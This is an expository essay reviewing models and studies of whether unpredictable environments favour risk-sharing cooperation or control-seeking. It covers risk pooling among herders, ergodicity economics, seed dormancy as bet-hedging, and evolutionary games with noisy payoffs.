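# Does Environmental Unpredictability Favour Cooperation or Control?

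## What unpredictability, cooperation and control mean here

Environmental unpredictability is variation in conditions that an agent cannot foresee when it must act. The agent may be an animal, a household, a firm or a state, and the conditions may be rainfall, prices, disease or the conduct of neighbours. Biologists, economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied how agents cope with such variation. Some of their work links unpredictability to cooperation, in which an agent accepts a loss or gives up a gain, and another agent or the group benefits. Other work links it to control-seeking, which means acting to narrow the range of what can happen, if necessary by dominating, absorbing or removing other agents.

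Unpredictability could plausibly favour either cooperation or control. A hunter who comes home with nothing can still eat if a neighbour had better luck. In *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016) quote a resident of Siberia's Kamchatka Peninsula, where many people live by fishing, herding and foraging, as saying that in the North "a loner doesn't survive". But the hunter cannot fully predict what the neighbour will do. The neighbour may accept help one year and refuse to give it the next, or come with his brothers and take the hunter's stored food. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that where no common power keeps people in check, mutual distrust leaves "no way for any man to secure himself, so reasonable, as anticipation". By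 anticipation he meant mastering others, by force or trickery, until no one is left who is strong enough to be a danger.

### Variance and harshness

Suppose a household's harvest is always 10 sacks. In a second case, it is 5 or 15 sacks with equal chance, so the average is still 10 but the spread is larger. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. In a third case, the harvest is 10 sacks but has a 40% chance of being lost entirely, which makes it more variable and also lowers the average to 6. Harshness means a low average level of resources or survival, as distinct from the variation around it. If households in the third case share more food than households in the first, we can't tell from that comparison whether variation or poverty caused the sharing. Comparing the second case with the first isolates the effect of variation, but that kind of comparison is much rarer in nature.

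Variation can hurt or help an agent, depending on how the average compares with what the agent needs. *Risk-sensitive adaptive tactics* (Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker, 1999) explains this with a choice between a sure amount *k* and an equal chance of *k* + *c* or *k* − *c*. An animal with more than enough food gains little from the extra *c* but loses a good deal from the shortfall, so it does better with the sure amount. An animal already in deficit may starve on the sure amount, so it does better to gamble.

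The same reasoning applies to sharing. Suppose each household needs 8 sacks to get through the winter, and two households with independent harvests pool everything and split it equally.

| Harvest | Average | Variance | Chance of at least 8 alone | Chance of at least 8 after an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 or 15, equal chance | 10 | 25 | 50% | 75% |
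| 10, with a 40% chance of nothing | 6 | 24 | 60% | 36% |

The two variable harvests have almost the same variance, but equal splitting helps in one and does serious harm in the other, where a lucky household with 10 sacks gives away 5 and neither household gets through the winter. Maasai herders in East Africa have partnerships called *osotua*, whose sharing rule avoids this harm. *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* (Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule: a partner asks only when in real need and only for the amount needed, and the other gives if he has enough to spare. Under that rule the chance of getting through the winter is 75% in the second case and 60% in the third, so sharing is never worse than not sharing. Cronk's principles of effective risk pooling include that members meet their own needs before they help anyone else.

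This arithmetic leaves out storage. A household that could keep its surplus from a year of 15 sacks would depend less on its neighbour. Winterhalder and colleagues list the lack of carry-over as a limitation of threshold models of this kind.

### Variation that an agent can foresee

Variable conditions are unpredictable only to the extent that the agent lacks cues to what is coming. Winter is colder than summer, for example, but people expect the change. Researchers have had trouble measuring unpredictability in this sense. To show why, Liu, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Predictability in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, built two artificial temperature records. The first was a regular yearly wave with a little random noise. The second was the same record multiplied by five, so it had the same rhythm but wider swings. They scored both with three measures that biologists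 use or have proposed, on which 1 means perfectly predictable.

A common measure of predictability sorts monthly temperatures into bins and scores how consistently each month falls into the same bin from year to year. With bins one degree wide, one temperature record scored 0.924 and another 0.803. With bins scaled to each record's range, both scored 0.691. A third measure, based on how strongly a record repeats at particular frequencies, gave both 0.796. Temperature near the equator is the most predictable on earth by the one-degree bins, because it hardly changes, and the least predictable by the other two measures, because it has so little seasonal rhythm. Whether a study finds more cooperation in unpredictable places may therefore depend on which measure it uses.

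Unpredictability has other meanings too. In research on human development, *Fundamental dimensions of environmental risk* (Ellis and colleagues, 2009) defines it as variation in harshness (rates of death and illness from outside causes) across space and time. An economist would more likely mean the spread of a household's income. Young, Frankenhuis and Ellis, in *Theory and measurement of environmental unpredictability*, complain that definitions in this field are often too loose to state in statistical terms.

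### Independent and shared shocks

Risk pooling is an arrangement in which agents share gains and losses so that each one's outcome varies less. Averaging the outcomes reduces variance only if the losses do not all coincide. If *n* households have independent harvests, each equally likely to be 5 or 15, the variance of an equal share is 25/*n*, which is 12.5 for two households and 2.5 for ten. If the same frost determines every harvest, the variance stays at 25 however many households join. Most real cases lie in between. When the correlation between any two harvests is *r*, the variance of a share is 25 × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which never falls below 25*r*. With a correlation of one half, a pool of a thousand households reduces variance no more than a pool of two households with independent harvests.

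People who rely on pools seem to know this. Cronk and colleagues report that Maasai in the drought-prone lowlands often look for partners in the wetter highlands, and that highlanders look for partners below. But a herd several days' walk away is harder to watch than a neighbour's, and the visibility of resources helps to keep cheating down.

### Unpredictable nature and unpredictable actors

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, define strategic uncertainty as uncertainty about the "purposeful behavior of other players", which includes a neighbour's choices but not frost. Every sharing arrangement involves it, because a partner may work less because he expects help, or take help in his bad year and withhold it in yours.

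Evidence conflicts on whether people dislike uncertainty more when it comes from other people than when it comes from chance, as with the weather. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues asked people in six countries how likely a good outcome would have to be before they would give up a sure payment for a risky one. Participants generally demanded a higher probability when another person decided the outcome than when chance did. A later paper, *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, reports two laboratory studies with 841 participants in total. Participants risked their money more readily on a person than on a lottery, even though the average perceived chance of winning was the same. A general dislike of depending on others is therefore a weak basis for arguing that unpredictability leads to control.

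Known odds also differ from unknown ones. A household that knows its chance of total loss is 40% can work out how much to store or how many partners to find, but one that doesn't know the chance must first watch enough harvests to estimate it. Winterhalder and colleagues, following the economist Frank Knight, call known odds risk and unknown odds uncertainty, and point out that information can remove only uncertainty. Doubt about partners can help or harm cooperation. In the formal model of *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), not knowing how altruistic the other player is can sustain cooperation. But if a player also distrusts her own estimate of the odds, she shifts her beliefs towards the selfish types as a precaution, and cooperation can then collapse.

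### The possible responses

Cronk and colleagues sort responses to uncertainty into four strategies. An agent can retain risk, by absorbing losses or storing against them; avoid it, by relying less on things that vary; reduce it, by making losses rarer or smaller; or transfer it to others, through insurance and sharing. *Bad Year Economics* (Halstead and O'Shea, 2004) collects cases from hunting bands to modern states, in which the recurring responses were moving, diversifying, storing and exchanging. The responses differed with the level of risk. Storage by one household is self-insurance, meaning protection against variation without help from others or power over them. Moving away is similar, since it also requires nothing from anyone else, provided there is somewhere to go.

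Control over other actors is an extension of risk reduction. Cronk and colleagues give the example of herders who build fences against predators and thieves. A herder who subdues or kills the thieves has the same aim. But removing other actors only reduces the variation they cause. It doesn't prevent drought, and it eliminates people who might have helped during the next one.

Absorption complicates any attempt to match cooperation to natural risk and control to human risk, because even a purely natural hazard can give an agent a reason to dominate if pooling is valuable and the partner is unreliable. A household that seizes its neighbour's field has two harvests to average, as it would under a sharing agreement, and no longer depends on the neighbour's good faith. However, it has to fight for the field and then guard it.

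Cooperation and control can also occur together. Hobbes warned that anyone who plants or builds can expect others to arrive "with forces united" to take it from him. Those raiders must cooperate with each other to succeed, as groups that attack other groups generally must. His remedy was a power strong enough to overawe everyone, which would make it safe to farm and trade. In that case, control protects cooperation. Reports of more "cooperation" under threat should therefore be checked for who benefits from it and whom it is directed against.

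### The prisoner's dilemma, and what "favoured" means

Much of the theory uses a single game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each entry is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, but if both players defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

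Cooperation can survive if the game is repeated. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*, and both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*), while defecting now is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. An environment that makes it uncertain whether a partner will be alive or nearby next year lowers *p*, which weakens cooperation even as the need for it rises.

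The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which either player can opt out, leaving both with a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, say 2. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who expects defection does better to leave. Opting out is roughly like self-insurance, which is safer than relying on a bad partner but pays less than working with a good one. Neither player can subdue the other in this game, so a finding that unpredictability reduces cooperation in it is evidence of more defection but provides little evidence about control.

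In some sharing problems, by contrast, each partner does best by doing what the other does, so the difficulty is getting both to start giving according to need. In a computer simulation that Cronk and colleagues describe, 30% of herders survived fifty years when both partners gave according to need, and 25% when both kept track of debts. Someone whose partner gave according to need did slightly better by doing the same (30% against 29.5%), and someone whose partner kept track of debts did better by keeping track too (25% against 23%).

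A strategy can be "favoured" in three senses. Natural selection favours it if its users leave more descendants. Over many generations, this depends on how much their reproductive success varies as well as on its average, because variation lowers the long-run growth rate. Rational choice favours a strategy if it is the best reply to what others are likely to do. In a looser sense, a strategy is favoured if people and organisations adopt it in practice. A strategy can be favoured in one sense but not another. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in 1950, the players did not settle on the constant defection that the theory prescribed.

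### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and which assumption it depends on, but not whether real agents meet those assumptions. Experimenters can raise the variance while holding the average fixed, and can separate one form of cooperation from another. In Howe and colleagues' games in Kamchatka, players gave generously to those who had lost everything, yet contributed no more to the group's joint work. But such games last a few hours and involve modest sums, about a day's wage in Kamchatka. Observational records cover real droughts, wars and bankruptcies, in some cases over centuries, but low averages, wide variation and shared shocks tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues warn that putting many correlated climate measures into one analysis can produce spurious interpretations.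 When Winterhalder and colleagues reviewed the research in 1999, anthropologists had rich accounts of how people live with risk but rarely used formal models, while biologists had the models but lacked observations of risk-sensitive behaviour in natural settings.

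## Mathematical models of sharing risk and hedging alone

In the earlier example, whether households gained or lost from pooling depended on how much food they needed for one winter. Over many years, variation does damage even when nobody is close to starving, because what an agent has this year determines how much it can grow next year. A good or bad year multiplies herds, seed stocks, savings and populations instead of adding or removing a fixed amount.

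### Why variation slows growth

Suppose a herd grows by 45% in a good year and shrinks by 35% in a bad one, with an equal chance of each. The average yearly change is +5%. But a herd of 100 that has one good year and one bad year, in either order, ends with about 94 animals (100 × 1.45 × 0.65). Two good years would leave 210 animals and two bad years 42. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 110, as expected from 5% annual growth, but the herd shrinks in three of the four.

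The gap widens with time. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and took 100 bets in a row. Each bet raised their wealth by 50% or cut it by 40%. At the end, mean wealth was $22,303 and median wealth was 52 cents. A few very lucky people accounted for the high mean.

A gain of some fraction *s* followed by an equal loss multiplies a fortune by (1 + *s*)(1 − *s*), or 1 − *s*². Variation lowers growth by about *s*² over two years, or *s*²/2 a year. If *m* is average growth and *s* is volatility (the standard deviation of yearly changes), the long-run growth rate is *m* − *s*²/2. This formula is exact in the standard continuous model, geometric Brownian motion, and close enough for yearly steps. The herd above has *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.4, so its long-run rate is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, and a typical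 herd halves about every 23 years. Biologists express the same idea with the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 1.45 × 0.65, or 0.97 a year.

### What sharers gain

If variation lowers growth, agents can grow faster by sharing their gains and losses. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) calculates how much faster. In its model, *N* agents start each period with equal resources. Each agent's resources then grow or shrink by a random shock of its own, and the agents pool everything and split it equally. As with the harvests earlier, pooling cuts the variance to *s*²/*N* if the shocks are independent and to *s*²[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]/*N* if they have a correlation of *r*. With independent shocks, each sharer's long-run growth rate is therefore *m* − *s*²/(2*N*).

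| Herders sharing | Long-run growth, independent shocks | Long-run growth, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.042 | +0.006 |
| No limit | +0.05 | +0.01 |

When two herders with independent luck share risk, their herds grow instead of shrinking, even though their average year is unchanged. Most of the benefit comes from the first few partners. If the correlation between herders' luck is above 0.625, these herds won't grow however many partners share the risk.

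The gain from pooling is a sharer's growth rate minus a lone herder's, which equals (*s*²/2)(1 − 1/*N*)(1 − *r*). This doesn't depend on average growth *m*, so in this model harshness has no effect on how much pooling adds. More variation around the same average raises the gain, as long as some of the extra variation is independent. Unlike the herders in this model, the households that lost by splitting a poor harvest had a minimum need.

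The derivation doesn't require several owners, either. If one person kept four herds in separate valleys and evened them up every year, the herds would also grow at 0.03. In *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008), Yaari and Solomon acknowledge that the mathematics was already known from investors who rebalance their own portfolios. They applied it to independent, self-interested individuals and found that unconditional cooperation is a normal outcome when gains and losses multiply. The formula gives a reason to combine independent risks, but no reason to prefer partnership to seizing the neighbours' herds, because it omits the costs of fighting and of enforcing agreements.

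Wealth has to stay spread across the separate risks, whoever is in charge. In Stojkoski, Utkovski and colleagues (2019), *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion*, agents share only with their neighbours in a network. They still do better than they would alone, but well-connected agents accumulate more than others, which slows the network's growth. By the paper's formula, if one of four herders holds 70% of the animals and the others hold 10% each, growth falls from 0.03 to about 0.008, because most of the animals depend on one herder's luck.

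### Whom a group should refuse

Real partners differ in skill and luck. Peters and Adamou extend the model to unequal agents and derive a condition for admitting a new member: the existing members must grow faster with the newcomer than without. Two herders with the figures above grow at 0.01 together. If a third joined with the same average growth but a different volatility, *x*, and all three shared equally, the growth rate would be 0.05 − (0.16 + 0.16 + *x*²)/18, which is above 0.01 only if *x* is below about 0.63.

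This rule is fairly permissive. A herder with a volatility of 0.6 would see his herd shrink at 0.13 a year if he were alone, yet the pair still gains by taking him in. Larger groups are a little choosier. When averages are equal and shocks independent, a group of *N* equal members gains from a newcomer whose variance is less than 2 + 1/*N* times that of a member. The limit is three times for a lone herder and close to twice for a big group. A newcomer's average growth can also be somewhat low. A lone herder with *m* = 0.05 gains from any equally volatile partner whose average growth is above −0.03.

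The pair's refusal to admit a third herder also depends on the assumption that all members hold equal shares. At a volatility of 0.7, a third herder with an equal share would cut the pair's growth from 0.01 to 0.005. If he held only 14% of the animals after each division and the others held 43% each, all three herds would grow at about 0.016. His smaller share would work like an insurance premium that a riskier member pays to join.

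At most, then, the model justifies excluding the volatile herder. It gives no reason to subdue or kill him, because once he is outside the group his bad years don't affect its members. But the model assumes that he can't steal from them, attack them or crowd their pasture. Peters and Adamou let every agent grow without limit, and they note that their equation would poorly describe growth held back by space, scarce resources or predators. Where two herds compete for the same grass, a neighbour's good year may harm the group, and its members could benefit from removing him.

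### Whether sharing survives free choice

The basic model assumes that sharing is built in and no one can leave. That is reasonable for the cells Peters and Adamou had in mind, which stick together after a mutation and share nutrients through their membranes, but herders can leave. Suppose two herders start with 100 animals each, and after one year one has 145 and the other 65. An equal split gives each 105. If the lucky herder leaves with his 145 animals before the split, his expected herd at every later date is 38% larger than if he stays.

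Peters and Adamou reply that an agent should care about its own growth over time, not an average over imagined futures. In *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* (2022), the published version of their paper, they say they do not consider cheating or walking away. Even by their own measure, the lucky herder has some reason to leave. For about eight years, a typical herd that starts at 145 and grows at −0.03 stays larger than one that starts at 105 and grows at 0.01. A herder who is old, in debt or expecting to move away may not care what happens after that. The herder also faces the same temptation after every lucky year.

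The model also assumes that sharing takes no time or resources. With the figures above, a second herder raises the first herder's growth rate by 0.04 a year, but an eleventh raises the rate of each of the other ten by less than 0.001. If the meetings, travel and monitoring needed for each extra member lowered everyone's growth rate by 0.001 a year, growth would be fastest in a group of nine.

*Stable cooperation emerges in stochastic multiplicative growth* (Fant, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2023) models two agents who each choose the rate at which they pay wealth into a common pool, which is divided equally. If both care only about long-run growth and their luck is independent from one moment to the next, the best reply to a partner who shares something is to share more than the partner does. Each therefore has a reason to outdo the other until both share everything. Neither agent rewards or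 punishes the other, so cooperation here does not rely on the mutual deterrence that sustains it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

This result depends on a long horizon. As long as both partners share something, the ratio between their fortunes keeps returning to the same range, so both grow at the same long-run rate. The partner who shares less is usually richer, but his fortune grows no faster, and his holding back slows the growth of both. Over a short period, being richer matters more than growing faster. Fant and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which pairs shared for a set number of rounds before reproducing. When pairs stayed together for 2,000 rounds, the fraction they shared rose towards 100% within 50 generations, and when they stayed together for 20 rounds, it fell towards zero. Two thousand rounds is plausible for cells or for people who share food daily, but a partnership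 that pools one harvest a year would rarely last much more than 20 rounds.

If sharing carries a small cost *c* per unit shared, agents settle at a limited rate of about *s*²(1 − *r*)/(4√*c*). Doubling the volatility *s* quadruples that rate, while a higher correlation *r* lowers it. Agents also share less when good or bad luck tends to persist. For patient agents, therefore, more variation leads to more voluntary sharing, provided the variation affects each agent separately.

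Free-riders are much harder to cope with than a partner who shares a little less. Stojkoski, Karbevski and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments*, calculate what proportion of a group must share for the sharers to do better than they would alone, when the rest take from the pool without contributing. With *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.4, a group of ten needs 93%, so a single free-rider makes sharing worse than going alone. The threshold is high because sharers pool everything they own each round, and the free-rider takes a tenth of it. Free-riders would take less from arrangements that cover only losses.

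A later master's thesis suggests that unpredictability can also make sharing harder to establish. Garcia (2025), in *The Role of Information in the Evolution and Stability of Cooperation*, extended the model of Fant and colleagues to two agents who bet on the state of their surroundings using noisy signals. The agents can share wealth and divide a fixed amount of information between them. Full sharing with equal information is stable, but the agents reach it from fewer starting points when there is less information to divide. From other starting points, one agent ends up with all the information and keeps nearly all its wealth, while the other puts most of its wealth into the pool.

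### Whether long-run growth is the right measure

These arguments all assume that agents seek, or that evolution favours, the highest long-run growth rate of a single fortune or lineage. Peters and others have built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this idea. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes it as growth optimisation, an old approach, with "a new metaphysical justification", and argues that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. A person who maximises long-run growth behaves as though the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, but some people take more or less risk than this implies. This limits what the models can establish about rational choice, though it doesn't affect the calculations of growth rates.

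Collins's objection concerns natural selection and is more damaging to the evolutionary claim. He simulated two types of asexual animal. One always leaves exactly one offspring. The other, the gamblers, leaves 0.6 or 1.5 on average with equal chance, and each animal's luck is independent. Under the long-run growth formula, the gamblers should decline by about 5% a generation. Instead they increase by about 5%, even though they share nothing, because the luck of thousands of separate gambles averages out in each generation. If all the descendants of one ancestor had the same luck within each generation, nearly all of those family lines would dwindle, as the formula predicts. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023) make the same distinction mathematically in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*. When risks are independent, maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and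 when risks are shared, it is equivalent to choosing the portfolio with the highest long-run growth.

This is a problem for the idea that cooperation evolved because it pools risk. If shocks strike each individual separately, a common gene already avoids most of the loss from variation without any sharing. If one shock strikes the entire population, the gene does suffer that loss, but pooling can't reduce it. Pooling helps a lineage most when shocks strike whole families but not the whole population, as when a frost ruins all of one family's fields and spares those in the next valley. It also helps while a gene is still rare. When Collins started with a single gambler, the type failed to spread in about 70% of runs.

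### Hedging alone

When bad years hit everyone at once, an agent can still spread its risk over time. Desert rainfall is unpredictable, and if all of a plant's seeds sprout before a drought, its line ends. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models this problem. In the model's simplest form, a good year has probability *p*, and each sprout then yields *Y* seeds. A bad year kills every sprout, but dormant seeds always survive.

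If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, the stock is multiplied by 1 + *g*(*Y* − 1) in a good year and by 1 − *g* in a bad one. The long-run growth rate is *p* log(1 + *g*(*Y* − 1)) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *g*). If *pY* is more than 1, this rate is highest when *g* = (*pY* − 1)/(*Y* − 1). For *p* = 0.5 and *Y* = 5, the best fraction is 0.375.

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run yearly multiple |
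|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

Full germination has the highest average but ends in extinction. Germinating 75% of the seeds is no better in the long run than germinating none. Dormancy becomes more valuable when yields vary more around the same average. If good years come half as often but yield twice as much (*p* = 0.25, *Y* = 10), the average yield per sprout is still 2.5, but the best fraction to germinate falls to about 0.17. Poorer average conditions also favour dormancy. With *p* = 0.5 and a yield of only 3, the best fraction is 0.25, so we can't tell from a high rate of dormancy alone whether a plant is adapted to variation or to poor average conditions.

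Dormancy is an example of bet-hedging, which lowers a lineage's average reproductive success but also makes it vary less, so the lineage grows faster in the long run. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, distinguish two kinds. In diversified bet-hedging, one genotype produces individuals that differ, as when some seeds sprout and others stay dormant, so that they don't all fail together. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual uses a low-risk strategy. For example, a bird that always lays a small clutch may raise fewer young on average than one that lays a large clutch, but lose fewer in bad years. Some biologists explain helping relatives to breed in the same way. Haaland and colleagues count a low-risk strategy as bet-hedging only if it reduces the average number of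 offspring.

They also simulated when playing safe evolves. A safe option yielded 1.8, and a risky one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal chance, an average of 2. When animals chose once in a lifetime and all the gamblers had the same luck, the population evolved to play safe. When each gambler had separate luck, the population evolved to gamble, even though half of it then left hardly any offspring. It also evolved to gamble when animals made ten such choices before breeding, however closely their luck was linked, because good and bad results evened out within a lifetime. Bet-hedging is therefore more likely to shape rare decisions, such as when to breed or migrate, than the daily search for food.

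A herder can also reduce his risk alone by keeping part of his wealth in a form that neither grows nor shrinks, such as grain that doesn't spoil. If a fraction *f* is in animals, long-run growth is *fm* − *f*²*s*²/2, which is highest when *f* = *m*/*s*². With *m* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.4, he should hold 31% of his wealth in animals and restore that proportion every year. He then grows at about 0.008, almost as fast as two herders who share everything and store nothing. Four sharers with independent luck grow at 0.03. But four whose luck has a correlation of 0.5 don't grow at all, so a lone herder with such a store does better. He also has no partner who might leave after a good year.

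## Evolutionary games with noisy payoffs and mistaken moves

Even a herder who relies on his own stored grain lives among people who share and people who take from those who share. Evolutionary game theory studies which of these types becomes more common. Its players follow fixed strategies and don't have to reason. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because their users leave more offspring or because others copy them.

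### The replicator equation

Let *x* be the share of cooperators in a large population, and let the payoff gap *G* be the average payoff to cooperators minus the average payoff to defectors. The replicator equation gives the rate of change of *x* as *s* × *x*(1 − *x*) × *G*. The strength of selection, *s*, measures how much payoffs affect who reproduces or gets copied. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when one of them has disappeared.

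Suppose a cooperator pays 1 to give each partner a benefit of 3, and everyone meets everyone. Cooperators and defectors receive the same benefits on average, so cooperators always earn 1 less, and their share of the population falls towards zero from any starting point. A harsher environment that takes 2 from every payoff neither helps nor hurts cooperation in this model, because the change in the cooperators' share depends only on the difference between the two groups' payoffs.

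### Noise in the payoffs

In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) let a random draw shift the payoffs at every time step. The draw averages zero and affects everyone at once, like the weather. This adds a term to the payoff gap *G*, so the rate of change becomes *s* × *x*(1 − *x*) × [*G* + (1/2 − *x*)*D*²], where *D* is the difference between the noise in a cooperator's payoff and the noise in a defector's. If the noise moves all payoffs equally, *D* is zero and the equation reduces to the old one.

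A square can't be negative, so the extra term helps cooperators when they are fewer than half the population and hurts them when they are more than half. In the example above, *G* is −1. If the noise is *k* times each payoff, *D*² is *k*², and the bracket equals zero when *x* = 1/2 − 1/*k*². Cooperators therefore persist once *k* exceeds √2, or about 1.41. If cooperation instead paid 1 more than defection, cooperators would take over without noise but settle at 1/2 + 1/*k*² with enough noise.

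| Noise, *k* | Cooperators, if they earn 1 less | Cooperators, if they earn 1 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 39% | 61% |
| 5 | 46% | 54% |

Noise helps whichever strategy is rarer, so it can save cooperators from extinction but can't make them a majority where defection has the higher average payoff.

In other games, the initial share of cooperators also matters. Wang and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator loses 1. By their equation, cooperation dies out if *k* is below about 1.22 and always survives if *k* is above 1.41. Between these values, its survival depends on the initial share. At *k* = 1.3, a population that starts with more than about 5% cooperators settles at 28%, and one that starts with fewer loses them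 all.

These values of *k* understate how much noise the result requires, because Wang and colleagues rescale the noise by the square root of selection strength. At *s* = 0.1, a *k* of 2 means that the raw noise has a standard deviation about 6 times the size of the payoffs. Noise that large reverses the sign of every payoff in about 44% of time steps. In those steps, cooperating is the selfish choice, because the "cooperator" gains and the partner loses. This partly explains why cooperators survive in this example. When selection is strong, the noise only needs to be about as large as the payoffs, but it must still reverse the payoff gap fairly often.

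### Why the rarer strategy gains

Suppose 10% of players cooperate. In periods that favour cooperation, a cooperator is three times as likely to be copied as a defector, and in bad periods a third as likely. The chance that the next player copied is a cooperator is then 25% in a good period and 3.6% in a bad one, for an average of 14.3%. If 90% of players cooperate, the chances are 96.4% and 75%, for an average of 85.7%. In both cases the rarer type gains on average, because its share can rise more when conditions favour it than it can fall when they don't.

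But the gain depends on only a few players changing strategy at a time. If the whole population copied at once, a good period would raise the share of cooperators from 10% to 25%, and a bad one would return it to 10%. Wang and colleagues also tried noise that persists from one step to the next. The outcomes were similar as long as conditions changed faster than the mix of strategies did, but different when conditions changed much more slowly, as in a drought that outlasts several rounds of copying.

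The effect of noise also depends on how players copy each other. In the rule above, all players compete at once to be copied. Under another common rule, pairwise comparison, a player looks at one other player and is more likely to switch the further behind it is. A defector is then as likely to switch when cooperation is ahead as a cooperator is when cooperation is behind by the same amount, so the swings cancel out and noise has no effect. Since biologists and economists often choose between these rules for convenience, a result that appears under only one of them is weak evidence about real populations.

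Fitness in this model rises exponentially with payoff. If it rises linearly instead, noise favours the strategy whose payoff varies less. That would favour any form of cooperation that made its users' incomes steadier, but the payoff tables in Wang and colleagues' examples don't include one. Their noise mostly affects all players at once, so pooling can't reduce it, and cooperators benefit from it for reasons unrelated to insurance.

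### A simulation with uncertain resources

Simulations can include deaths, neighbours and places, which the replicator equation leaves out. In *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007) simulated agents that drift around a plane, use up resources to stay alive and die if they run out. Each agent inherits a probability of cooperating, with a small random change, and repeatedly meets one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two cooperators split a bonus. An agent that competes against a cooperator takes the whole bonus, and the cooperator ends up with less than it would have had alone. The simulation then draws each agent's new resources at random from a distribution around the payoff, whose spread represents the uncertainty of the environment.

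Andras and colleagues simulated 20 populations of about 1,500 agents at each of three levels of uncertainty, for about 17 average lifetimes. Among the populations that survived, more uncertainty led to a higher stable level of cooperation. The researchers suggest that cooperation works like an insurance scheme, in which agents share uncertainties they would otherwise face alone.

The design doesn't establish that explanation. Cooperating changes an agent's average payoff, but the spread is the same whatever the agents do, so the payoff table includes no direct risk pooling. A higher average does help agents stay above their living costs, which may matter more when the spread is wide. But offspring also start close together, so cooperators often meet relatives. And as uncertainty rises, the bonus is more often zero, which removes the temptation to compete for it. Andras and colleagues acknowledge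 that they have no mathematical result that unambiguously explains the simulation.

They also argue that harshness favours cooperation by making resources seem more variable. Suppose food items are worth 2, 6, 10 or 14, with equal probability. The average is 8 and the variance is 20. In a colder place, finding and eating an item takes more energy, so the smallest isn't worth picking up and counts as zero. The variance of the usable food rises to 26.75, but the average falls to 7.5, so this is not a mean-preserving spread.

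### Places that change and levels that change

*Environmental variability promotes the evolution of cooperation among geographically dispersed groups* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2025) compares two kinds of environmental variability. Under regional variability, rich places become poor and poor places rich, but the total stays the same. Under universal variability, conditions improve or worsen everywhere, but the same places stay rich. This is roughly the difference between shocks that hit places separately and shocks that hit them all at once.

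Their model places 100 groups of people in a circle. The group at the richest spot gets resources of 1, and resources fall by 0.02 with each step away from it. Each group needs 0.5. A cooperating group puts anything above that into a joint pot with one partner. The pot grows by a factor of up to 2, and the two groups split it equally. Groups that still fall short copy the strategy of another group, usually a rich one, and replace all their partners. Every group starts as a defector, and 1% of copied strategies change at random.

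Cooperation didn't evolve when the richest spot never moved, but about 10% of groups cooperated when it moved by at most one place per generation. Larger moves made little difference beyond that if pots grew by a factor of 1.7 or less, but raised cooperation further at 1.8 or more. Universal variability never raised cooperation above about 30%. When Inaba and Akiyama combined regional variability with large universal swings, regional variability lost nearly all its effect.

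Regional variability gives partners a reason to insure each other, because a group that is rich now can lift a poor partner over the threshold and may need help later. But Inaba and Akiyama attribute most of the effect to two other processes. When rich places move, a poor group that has happened to switch to cooperation may suddenly become rich, and others copy it. Cooperators who support each other then attract more partners, and the network develops a few well-connected groups, which makes cooperation easier to keep. Large universal shocks push nearly every group below the threshold at once, so all the groups end their partnerships and this network never forms.

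Cooperation remained unstable even under regional variability, rising and falling sharply within single runs. Starting all groups as defectors also exaggerates the result, because anything that helps rare strategies to spread will then look like an increase in cooperation.

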